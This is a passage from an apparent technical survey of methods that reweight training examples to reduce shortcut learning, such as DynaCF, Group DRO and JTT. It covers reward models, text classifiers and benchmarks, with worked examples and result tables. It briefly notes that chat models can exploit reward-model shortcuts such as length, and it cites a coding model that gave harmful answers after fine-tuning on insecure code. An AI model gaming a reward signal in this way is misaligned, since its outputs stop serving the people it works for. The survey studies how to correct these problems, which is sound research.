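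Extra training could matter a lot in question answering, where runs lasted only two epochs. SQuAD 1.1 has about 88,000 training questions, so a twentieth of them makes up about 365 batches of 12, and ordinary fine-tuning makes about 730 updates over the two epochs. If CAT's warm-up takes the first 300 steps, the remaining 430 batches get two updates each, for 1,160 updates in total. The paper's largest gain comes from this setting, and the gains shrink as more data makes the runs longer. The classification runs lasted 20 or 30 epochs, so a shortage of updates is less likely to explain the gains there.

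The choice of settings could also have favoured CAT. Wang and colleagues searched over the distribution of the mixing coefficient, the clipping limits and the adversarial steps, among other settings, but do not describe a validation set separate from the test set. If they chose settings by test accuracy, CAT had more chances than ERM to score well by luck. They also removed outlying runs of the larger models before averaging and reported no measure of spread for any result.

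A search of arXiv found no replication or later use of the method, and the missing code would make replication difficult.

### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model scores responses to prompts. Developers use these scores to train chat models to produce high-scoring responses, so a chat model can learn to exploit any shortcut the reward model has picked up.

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each has a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that a judge chose and a response $y^-$ that the judge rejected. If $r$ is the reward model's score, the margin is

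$$m = r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)$$

The usual loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The model converts the margin $m$ into a probability $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ that the judge prefers $y^+$, and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(m)$. A margin of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, and a margin of −1 gives a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31.

Length is a common shortcut. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) quotes figures from earlier work showing that the longer response is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. Reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

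The benchmark RM-Bench measures how much a model relies on length and formatting. It contains correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts, each in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. On the Easy split the correct response has the richer style, on the Normal split the styles match, and on the Hard split the incorrect response has the richer style. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three splits.

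### How DynaCF sets its weights

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, June 2026) gives less weight to preference pairs on which the reward model seems to rely on style. It first applies simple rules to make up to four edited versions of each chosen response, or six for code. These label-preserving edits strip formatting, shorten redundant text, delete repetition and replace confident or flattering wording. Automatic checks discard any version that shares too few words with the original, and versions of maths and code answers must keep every number.

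The first 5% of training uses the ordinary loss. After that, the current model scores each chosen response and its $K$ edited versions against the unedited rejected response. If $m$ is the original margin and $m_k$ the margin with the $k$-th edited version, the sensitivity of the preference pair is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0]$$

The first term is the average margin shift. The second is the flip score, the share of edits after which the model prefers the rejected response, multiplied by a constant $\mu$ whose value Liu and colleagues do not give. The weight on the original loss is

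$$w = \max(0.1,\ 1 - s)$$

Suppose $\mu = 0.5$. If edits move a margin of 1.2 to 1.0 and 0.9, the average shift is 0.25 and the weight is 0.75. If they move a margin of 0.6 to 0.2 and −0.1, the average shift is 0.55, the flip score adds 0.25, and the weight is 0.20. A response with no valid edits keeps a weight of 1.

Liu and colleagues train for a single epoch, so each preference pair contributes to only one update and the model is unlikely to fit the data exactly. The theorems showing that weights lose their effect in long training therefore do not apply here.

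A simplified case shows what these weights can achieve. Take 100 preference pairs in which the responses differ only in length, with the longer one chosen in 60. Let $b$ be the margin that the model gives to the longer response. Ordinary training settles at $b = \ln(60/40) = 0.41$. Under DynaCF, shortening the chosen response in the 60 pairs removes the advantage of length, so the margin shifts by $b$ and the weight is $1-b$. In the other 40 the chosen response is already the short one, so we can suppose that it has no valid edit and keeps a weight of 1. Training then settles where

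$$b = \ln\frac{60\,(1-b)}{40}$$

which gives $b \approx 0.19$. The weights halve the reliance on length but do not remove it, because as $b$ approaches zero the weights return to 1 and the data favour longer responses again.

The result depends on editing only the chosen response. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest editing the rejected one too. But with the same formula, shortening the rejected response in the 40 pairs would also shift the margin by $b$, so all 100 pairs would have a weight of $1-b$ and the best $b$ would go back to 0.41.

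The flip score has a related flaw. As written, it counts every edit that leaves the margin negative, even if the margin was negative before the edit. If a model wrongly prefers a richly formatted response to a plain but correct one, a trivial edit to the plain response leaves the margin negative, and the preference pair loses weight. Such pairs should get more weight because they contradict the shortcut.

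### Results for DynaCF

Liu and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two open language models, on the HelpSteer3 preference data. These are the accuracies on RM-Bench:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary loss | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary loss | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
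| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

Accuracy rose on the Hard split and barely changed on the Easy split, as expected if the models rely less on style. But much of that reliance remains, since the gap between Easy and Hard fell only from 50.0 to 41.1 points for the smaller model and from 40.5 to 36.0 for the larger one.

The smaller model scored 50.0% on the Hard split, which is chance level. Its accuracy also rose by 3.8 points on the Normal split, where the styles match, so less reliance on length and formatting cannot fully explain the improvement.

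Liu and colleagues also varied when and how often they computed the sensitivity scores. With scores fixed before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy fell from 69.0 to 66.4, below its accuracy with ordinary training. They explain that an untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivity scores identify the wrong examples. Computing the scores once after the warm-up gave 67.7. Recomputing them during training gave between 70.6 and 72.6, with higher accuracy for more frequent updates, and the full method reached 73.1.

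Adding the edited versions to training lowered the scores. Overall accuracy was 72.6 with a small additional loss on them and 71.8 with a loss three times as large.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many random seeds they used or how much the results varied between them. As a rough guide, Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a different reward model with five seeds and found standard deviations of 1.2 points on the Hard split and 0.7 overall. The 8.7-point gain on the Hard split is far larger than that, but the half-point differences between neighbouring settings could easily be due to chance. A control that shuffled the same weights among the preference pairs would also help by showing whether it matters which pairs lose weight.

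DynaCF measures sensitivity only to the cues it edits (length, formatting, verbosity and tone), and RM-Bench varies only length and formatting, so neither would reveal whether the model had come to rely on some other cue. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved that no score on a fixed set of responses, including RM-Bench accuracy, can show whether a correction will remove a bias from the chat model trained afterwards or replace it with another. In their experiment, a penalty on length made a chat model's answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate. Detecting such a replacement requires training a chat model on the corrected rewards, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

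### Fixed weights from a trained reward model

Weights can be useful even if they stay fixed during training. Wang, Donoway and Murfet computed one weight per preference pair from a finished reward model, then trained a new model with those fixed weights. Their method, called patterning, uses RM-Bench to specify which cues the model should stop using and does not edit any training examples.

"Empirical and Counterfactual Risk Minimisation" first trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs. It then sampled many slightly altered copies of the model and recorded how the loss on each training pair varied with the losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. If copies that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on the Hard split, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. It used these estimates to calculate the smallest set of changes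 to the pairs' weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Normal and Hard losses.

Over five seeds, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the Hard split and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the Easy split. The gap between them shrank from 45.2 to 17.0 points, while overall accuracy barely changed. On chat prompts the gap nearly disappeared, with 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, but accuracy on Normal was higher, at 74.3%. Style may therefore still affect individual verdicts, favouring the richer response on some prompts and counting against it on others. The weights had almost no effect on code.

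The weights also made the reward model worse at preferring helpful answers to unnecessary refusals. On the part of RM-Bench that tests this, Easy accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the judge had rejected a short refusal and chosen an answer at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 to 13.3 points and preserved the gain on the Hard split. In these pairs, length correlates with a real difference in quality, so weights that discourage reliance on length also discard useful information.

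This result narrows down why DynaCF's fixed scores failed. Fixed weights can work if they come from a model that has already learned the shortcut. But patterning also uses information that DynaCF lacks, because its weights target the same benchmark used to measure success. Wang, Donoway and Murfet also checked a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell by 1.4 points, though they had consulted it when choosing their settings.

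### A classifier with a counterfactual constraint

Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, combined counterfactual versions with weights differently. Their Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) uses the counterfactuals in a penalty and bases the weights on the model's mistakes.

Training has two stages. The first fine-tunes BERT with ERM and a penalty on correlations among the last layer's features, of which there are usually 128. The second retrains only the final layer. For each text, CCR makes one copy of the feature vector per feature, with that feature set to zero. A second penalty is meant to favour features that are both necessary and sufficient, so that the classifier gives the correct label with the feature and a wrong one without it.

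The formula in the paper does not match this aim. A standard lower bound, due to Pearl, is the probability of the correct label with the feature minus its probability without the feature. Zhou and Zhu instead subtract the probability of a wrong label without the feature. Suppose a feature is irrelevant and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 with or without it. Pearl's bound is 0, as it should be, while the printed formula gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the code follows the printed formula, the penalty encourages a classifier that does not depend on any single feature.

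Even the correct bound would not distinguish shortcuts from core features. When a classifier relies on a shortcut that agrees with the label, removing the shortcut makes the correct label less likely, so the shortcut counts as necessary.

Within each class, CCR separates the training examples that the first-stage model classified correctly from those it got wrong, using this split as a proxy for the unknown groups. It then weights each set by the inverse of its share of the whole dataset. If a class has 450 correct and 50 wrong examples in a dataset of 1,000, the weights are 2.2 and 20. Zhou and Zhu describe this as inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that an example with a given label has a given value of the shortcut.

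These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Shortcut | ERM | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Mention of a social group | 57.4% | 70.7% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Yelp reviews | Style of a famous author | 85.0% | 88.7% |
| Beer reviews | Comments on aroma or appearance | 90.0% | 93.0% |

Zhou and Zhu tested each part of their method separately on the Yelp reviews. The weights alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 85.7%, the counterfactual penalty alone to 85.8%, and the penalty on correlated features alone to 86.6%. Adding the weights to the other two parts raised it from 87.0% to 88.7%. They ran each experiment with a single seed, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

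### Which examples gain weight

*Beyond Uniform Credit* (Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu, February 2026) includes the controls that the CAT and DynaCF experiments lack. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu used reinforcement learning to train language models to solve school mathematics problems. They masked one step of the model's written reasoning at a time and measured how much less likely the final answer became. Steps that caused a larger drop got a higher weight, from 0.5 to 4.

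They compared these weights with equal weights, random weights and inverted weights, which favour the steps that matter least. For Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy averaged over three seeds was 84.3% with the counterfactual weights, 83.4% with equal ones, 82.5% with random ones and 81.9% with inverted ones. The counterfactual weights also did best on two other models, although at the end of training their advantage over equal weights was statistically significant on only one of the three models. The lower accuracy with inverted weights shows that it matters which steps get more weight, but the experiment did not test for shortcuts.

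Khandoga and colleagues mask calculations, which the answer should depend on, so they give more weight where the model is sensitive to the change. Liu and colleagues strip out formatting, which should not affect the score, so they give less weight where the model is sensitive. CAT's mixing changes both kinds of feature at once, which makes a drop in confidence harder to interpret.

| Method | More weight | Less weight |
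|---|---|---|
| Paired CRM | Examples on which the model is more confident than on their mixed versions | Examples on which it is less confident than on their mixed versions |
| DynaCF | Preference pairs whose margin stays positive and stable after edits | Preference pairs whose margin shifts or is negative after edits |
| Patterning | Preference pairs estimated to lower the Hard loss and raise the Easy loss | Preference pairs estimated to do the opposite |
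| CCR | Examples that the first-stage model misclassified | Examples that it classified correctly |
| Masked reasoning steps | Steps that make the answer more likely | Steps that make little difference |

Other recent methods have the same aim but don't use weights from counterfactual pairs. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reduces the weight of examples whose gradient updates would worsen performance on a validation set, which helps only if the shortcut fails in that set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses a language model to edit examples with suspicious phrases so that their labels change, and balances how often training draws each kind of example.

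Of these three rules, only CCR's would balance the hundred Spielberg reviews. Paired CRM gives the ninety positive and ten negative reviews about the same average weight. A rule like DynaCF's would give all hundred the minimum weight of 0.1, because deleting the name shifts the model's log-odds by 2.2 whichever label a review has. CCR's rule would give each of the ten negative reviews, which the model misclassifies, nine times the weight of each positive one, so the two groups would have equal total weight. It would also give this higher weight to a review that was among the ten only because its label was recorded wrongly.

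## Benchmarks of weighting without counterfactuals

CCR is one of many methods that give more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Most of them set the weights from the model's losses or from group labels, without altering any examples. Since 2019, researchers have compared them on a few shared benchmarks, each built around one known shortcut.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

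$$\min_f\ \max_g\ L_g(f), \qquad L_g(f) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how to train neural networks this way. Their algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1. At each step it updates the weights from the current losses,

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

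and then takes a gradient step to reduce $\sum_g q_g L_g$. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move.

The hundred Spielberg reviews form two groups, ninety positive and ten negative, each with a starting weight of 0.5. The ERM model's average losses on them are 0.105 and 2.303. With $\eta = 0.1$, the update multiplies the positive group's weight by $e^{0.0105} = 1.011$ and the negative group's by $e^{0.2303} = 1.259$, which gives 0.505 and 0.629. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.445 and 0.555. Each negative review now counts 11.2 times as much as each positive one, up from 9 times before the update.

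The gradient step then lowers the predicted probability that a Spielberg review is positive. If that probability drops below one half, the positive group has the higher loss and gains weight instead. The probability settles at one half, where the losses are equal and the name has no influence.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on CelebA, on MultiNLI and on a new dataset, Waterbirds, for which they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land. The background usually matches the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. These are the worst-group accuracies:

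| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, to a near-exact fit | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, to a near-exact fit | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

When models fit the training data almost exactly, Group DRO had no advantage on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, which is consistent with the theory that the effect of weights fades during training. Early stopping restored the advantage. A strong L2 penalty also restored it on the two image datasets, but not on MultiNLI.

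Small groups overfit more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before comparing groups. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% in models with a strong L2 penalty.

Fixed weights inversely proportional to group size came close to the best Group DRO results on Waterbirds (88.0% versus 91.4%) and CelebA (83.3% versus 88.9%). On MultiNLI they scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4% and far below Group DRO's 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex in the coefficients, some set of fixed weights leads to the same model as Group DRO. But finding those weights is no easier than running Group DRO, and for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, suitable weights may not exist.

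### Learning from Failure

Labelling every training example by group is expensive. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, avoided this by training two networks at once, one of them deliberately biased. They had found that a correlated feature does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of training images, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% when colour and digit were no longer correlated, while a network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%. Networks also learned the harmful shortcut early, so the examples that contradict it kept a high loss for longer.

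The biased network trains on the loss $(1 - p^a)/a$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label and $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is $p^a$ times the gradient of log loss, so the network concentrates on examples it already gets right. The other network trains on log loss, with the weight

$$w = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the biased network's log loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is its own.

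The Spielberg reviews show why the biased network needs the special loss. Suppose both networks can use only the name. If the biased network trained on log loss, both would predict a positive review with probability 0.9. Their losses would be equal on every review, so each weight would be one half and the shortcut would remain. With $a = 0.5$, the biased network predicts 0.988 instead. The positive reviews then get so little weight that the other network predicts about 0.03, which makes the name a sign of a bad review. A value of $a$ near 0.18 would bring the other network's prediction to one half, but choosing that value requires knowing how strong the shortcut is.

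Learning from Failure beat ERM on Colored MNIST only with its special loss, scoring 74.0% with that loss and 49.9% with log loss. On CelebA, it raised average accuracy over the four groups from ERM's 70.3% to 84.2%, close to the 85.4% of Group DRO, which used the gender labels.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, (a different team from the designers of DynaCF) proposed a simpler method, known as JTT. It trains an ERM model for a limited number of epochs and collects the training examples that this model misclassifies into an error set $E$. It then trains a new model from the start on

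$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

For the Spielberg reviews, the error set is the ten negative ones, and $\lambda = 9$ balances them against the ninety positive ones. With $\lambda = 50$, the best prediction would be a 15% probability of a positive review, so this method also needs a $\lambda$ that suits the strength of the shortcut.

These are the worst-group accuracies that Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues reported:

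| Method | Group labels for training examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. Average accuracy fell, for example from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA.

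JTT computes its error set once. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues recomputed the set from the current model during training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs, 72.1% every 20, and 88.6% every 50. They do not establish why. The model may learn the heavily weighted examples, which then leave the error set and lose their extra weight, so the shortcut could return.

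DynaCF's accuracy, by contrast, rose with more frequent updates. An edit can still change the model's score on an example after the model has fitted it and the error has disappeared. Group DRO also updates its weights constantly, but it multiplies the previous weight each time, so a group keeps the weight it gained from earlier losses until other groups catch up.

### Self-debiasing in language tasks

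Language models trained on MultiNLI (MNLI) tend to judge that one sentence entails another when the two share many words. The test set HANS exposes this shortcut. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) says that the second sentence of each HANS pair uses only words from the first, whether or not the first entails it. The paper's remedy required someone to identify the shortcut and build a classifier from features such as the share of overlapping words.

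In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) replaced that classifier with a copy of BERT trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs. With so little training, the copy learns mostly superficial patterns. They then weighted the main model's loss on each remaining training example by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the copy gives to the correct label.

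With a well-calibrated first model, this rule balances the Spielberg reviews exactly. The ninety positive reviews get a weight of 0.1 each and the ten negative ones 0.9, so each group totals 9. But Utama and colleagues preferred an overconfident first model because it identified biased examples better. At a confidence of 0.99, the totals would be 0.9 for the positive reviews and 9.9 for the negative ones.

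Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% of a version built with prior knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Utama and colleagues chose their settings using only training data, so this gain, unlike JTT's, required no shortcut labels at any stage.

They also raised accuracy on HANS to 69.7% by making the weights gradually more equal during training. But on a paraphrase task, when the weights became fully equal by the end, performance on the challenge set fell back to the level of ordinary training. The model had evidently picked up the shortcut late in training. *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021) reports that its own method's results vary widely between runs and notes that four earlier papers found the same.

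### Who chooses when to stop

JTT and Learning from Failure train without group labels, but the results in the table above relied on a validation set that had them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the stopping point and other settings that gave the highest worst-group validation accuracy. When they chose by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure's dropped to 44.1% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA.

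Worst-group accuracy can collapse late in training, but someone with group labels can keep a checkpoint from before the collapse. Sometimes only a few labels are needed. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though only 76.0% with half as many. But someone must already know what the shortcut is to label the groups.

ERM also benefits from tuning on worst-group accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method and selected the best combination and epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. ERM then scored 79.7% on CelebA, compared with about 47% in earlier papers, and its gap to Group DRO shrank from about 41 points to 7. Much of the special methods' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing them with a weaker version of ERM.

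Idrissi and colleagues also tested the simplest possible weighting, which makes the classes or the groups equally common in training. One version draws examples from rare groups more often. Another discards examples until all groups are as small as the smallest. The last column of this table subtracts the average loss in accuracy when they chose settings without group labels:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, no group labels for tuning |
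|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Equal classes, by drawing more often | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Equal groups, by drawing more often | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Equal groups, by discarding | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

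Balancing the classes, which requires no knowledge of the shortcut, did slightly better on average than JTT. Discarding examples gave the highest score on Waterbirds, even though it left only 224 of the 4,795 training images. It also depended least on regularisation. Without early stopping or a strong L2 penalty, it lost 1.5 points on average, compared with 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for drawing rare groups more often. Byrd and Lipton had likewise found that removing examples has a lasting effect, while the effect of weighting fades.

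MultiNLI is the exception, with Group DRO more than eight points ahead. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, so balancing the groups raises the share of such pairs to half. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this overcorrects for a shortcut that affects so little of the data. Group DRO raises a group's weight only as far as its losses require.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

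Choosing models by worst-group accuracy is still common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects both settings and checkpoints this way for all the methods it compares. By contrast, Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, used one optimiser for all methods and always took the model from the last epoch. The study fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, with three random seeds. It included Spawrious, a set of images of dogs in which the location is the shortcut. In the many-to-many split, several breeds share several locations. These are the worst-group accuracies, with standard deviations:

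| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1 ± 1.4% | 44.8 ± 3.0% | 34.1 ± 2.3% |
| JTT | 80.6 ± 0.8% | 49.8 ± 5.8% | 26.6 ± 4.9% |
| Group DRO | 86.3 ± 1.4% | 87.6 ± 3.8% | 40.2 ± 1.3% |

Group DRO's result on CelebA is close to the original 88.9%, so it didn't depend on picking the best epoch. JTT's result fell from 81.1% to 49.8%, and its remaining lead over ERM could be due to chance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lists 81.5% for JTT on CelebA. Other settings also differ between these studies, but the gap fits the earlier finding that JTT depends heavily on tuning. On Spawrious, JTT did worse than ERM, and even Group DRO misclassified most examples in its worst group.

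*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested Group DRO on much smaller training sets, most with 800 examples. Group DRO generally corrected shortcuts better than retraining only the last layer, but took longer to converge. On one synthetic dataset, accuracy rose in small groups but fell in large ones.

There is less evidence on large pretrained models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, that answer questions about images. It varied the share of training images on which a shortcut misleads, which has a similar effect to changing their weight. As the share rose, accuracy improved on misleading images, including those with kinds of shortcut absent from the fine-tuning data, but fell on ordinary images. The paper suggests the models may rely on shortcuts for some of their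 usual performance.

Some recent work on large language models changes the gradient instead of reweighting the training examples. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a coding model with 32 billion parameters that began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. The paper treats this as a shortcut and removes the part of each update that would increase reliance on it. This eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance gained on the coding task.

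### Mislabelled and hard examples

An example can have a high loss because it contradicts the shortcut, because its label is wrong, or because it is hard for some other reason. Rules based on loss give extra weight in all three cases.

Suppose a shortcut agrees with the true label in 950 of 1,000 examples, and annotators record 2% of labels wrongly. A model that follows the shortcut misclassifies 49 correctly labelled examples that contradict it. It also misclassifies 19 examples whose true label agrees with the shortcut but whose recorded label does not. Mislabelled examples therefore make up 2% of the dataset but 28% of the error set. If the shortcut agreed with the true label in 990 examples, mislabelled examples would make up about two thirds of the error set. Giving them extra weight does further damage, because their recorded labels also contradict the core feature.

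Group labels don't solve this problem if the class labels are wrong. If annotators had mislabelled 2% of the landbirds on land in Waterbirds as waterbirds, the group of waterbirds on land would contain about 70 mislabelled images and 56 genuine ones. Group DRO would then raise the weight of a group that is mostly errors.

Even with accurate labels, an error set contains many examples that are not counterexamples to the shortcut. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found that waterbirds on land made up 19% of JTT's error set on Waterbirds. Based on the rates they give for each group, waterbirds on water, which agree with the shortcut, made up more than half. They suggest that the first model misclassified these examples because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while swapping each example in the set for a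 random one from the same group barely changed it. JTT's success on this dataset therefore came partly from balancing the classes, which helps explain why simple class balancing did about as well.

The timing of learning can't distinguish the cases either. Nam and colleagues point out that networks are late to learn both randomly labelled examples and examples that contradict a shortcut.

One response is to give hard examples less weight. *FOSSIL* (Cha, Lee and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each weight by $e^{-d/T}$, where $d$ is the example's difficulty and $T$ changes during training. The rule is meant for rare classes and small datasets, but it would strengthen a shortcut. If $T = 1$ and difficulty is one minus the probability of the correct label, each positive Spielberg review gets a factor of 0.90 and each negative one 0.41. The best prediction from the name then rises from 90% to 95%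 positive.

Another response is to correct the labels before weighting. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes KNN-RAD, which compares each example with its nearest neighbours in the network's representation, corrects labels accordingly, and then retrains the last layer. If the representation strongly reflects the shortcut, this could wrongly relabel the images that the weighting depends on, because the nearest neighbours of a waterbird on land may be landbirds on land.

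### What one known shortcut can measure

A benchmark such as Waterbirds clearly tests whether a method improves accuracy where the background misleads. It would be a more informative test of paired CRM than the "on a bench" experiment, in which every example contained the phrase. But its four groups differ only in the bird and the background. If a model ignored the background and relied on some unnoticed property of the photographs that matched the label in 95% of every group, it would score 95% on its worst group, higher than any result above, without learning to recognise birds.

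Low worst-group accuracy is also ambiguous, because the model may be using the shortcut or may have seen too few examples of the group to recognise its members. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that a few examples don't capture the variety within a group, even with a large weight, and that groups get smaller when there is more than one shortcut. If a second shortcut also matched the label in 95% of the waterbirds on land, only about three of the 56 images would contradict both.

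Testing on other datasets can reveal some of what a single benchmark misses. Utama and colleagues compared two versions of a related method, which softens the training targets instead of changing the weights. The version aimed only at word overlap raised accuracy on HANS by 7.6 points, but on four other datasets for the same task it beat ordinary training on two and did worse on two. The version that detected superficial patterns automatically raised accuracy on HANS by 6.2 points and beat ordinary training on all four other datasets.

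## Training on the counterfactual examples themselves

Most of the methods above train on the original examples and change only how much each one counts. A trainer who has a counterfactual pair can also train on the altered version, either by adding it to the training set with its own label or by requiring the model to give both versions the same output.

### Three ways to use a pair

Let $x'_i$ be the altered version of example $x_i$, and $y'_i$ its correct label. Weighting minimises

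$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

and the altered version affects only the weight $w_i$. Counterfactual data augmentation trains on both versions:

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \ell(f(x'_i), y'_i)\right]$$

A pair constraint keeps the ordinary average loss, $\hat{R}(f)$, but restricts which models are allowed:

$$\min_f\ \hat{R}(f) \quad \text{subject to } f(x_i) = f(x'_i) \text{ for every pair}$$

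Augmentation works with both kinds of edit, whereas the constraint makes sense only for label-preserving edits.

Suppose an editor rewrites each of the hundred Spielberg reviews to express the opposite opinion but keeps Spielberg's name. The ninety positive reviews gain ninety negative counterparts, and the ten negative reviews gain ten positive ones. The name now appears in a hundred reviews of each kind, so it no longer predicts the label.

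Adding edited examples can also change an exact fit, which reweighting often cannot. In the earlier example with two positive reviews, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1), a linear model trained with squared loss reached the coefficients (5/6, 1/6, 1/3) under every weighting, so the name kept some influence. If we add a copy of the first review with the other name, (1, −1, 0), also labelled 1, the only exact fit is (1, 0, 0), which uses only the evaluative words. Requiring equal outputs for (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) gives the same result without a label for the copy.

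### Human-edited reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make label-changing edits to 2,440 IMDB film reviews. The workers had to reverse the opinion, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. Each edit took about five minutes and cost $0.65. These are the accuracies of a linear classifier and of BERT on original and edited test reviews:

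| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
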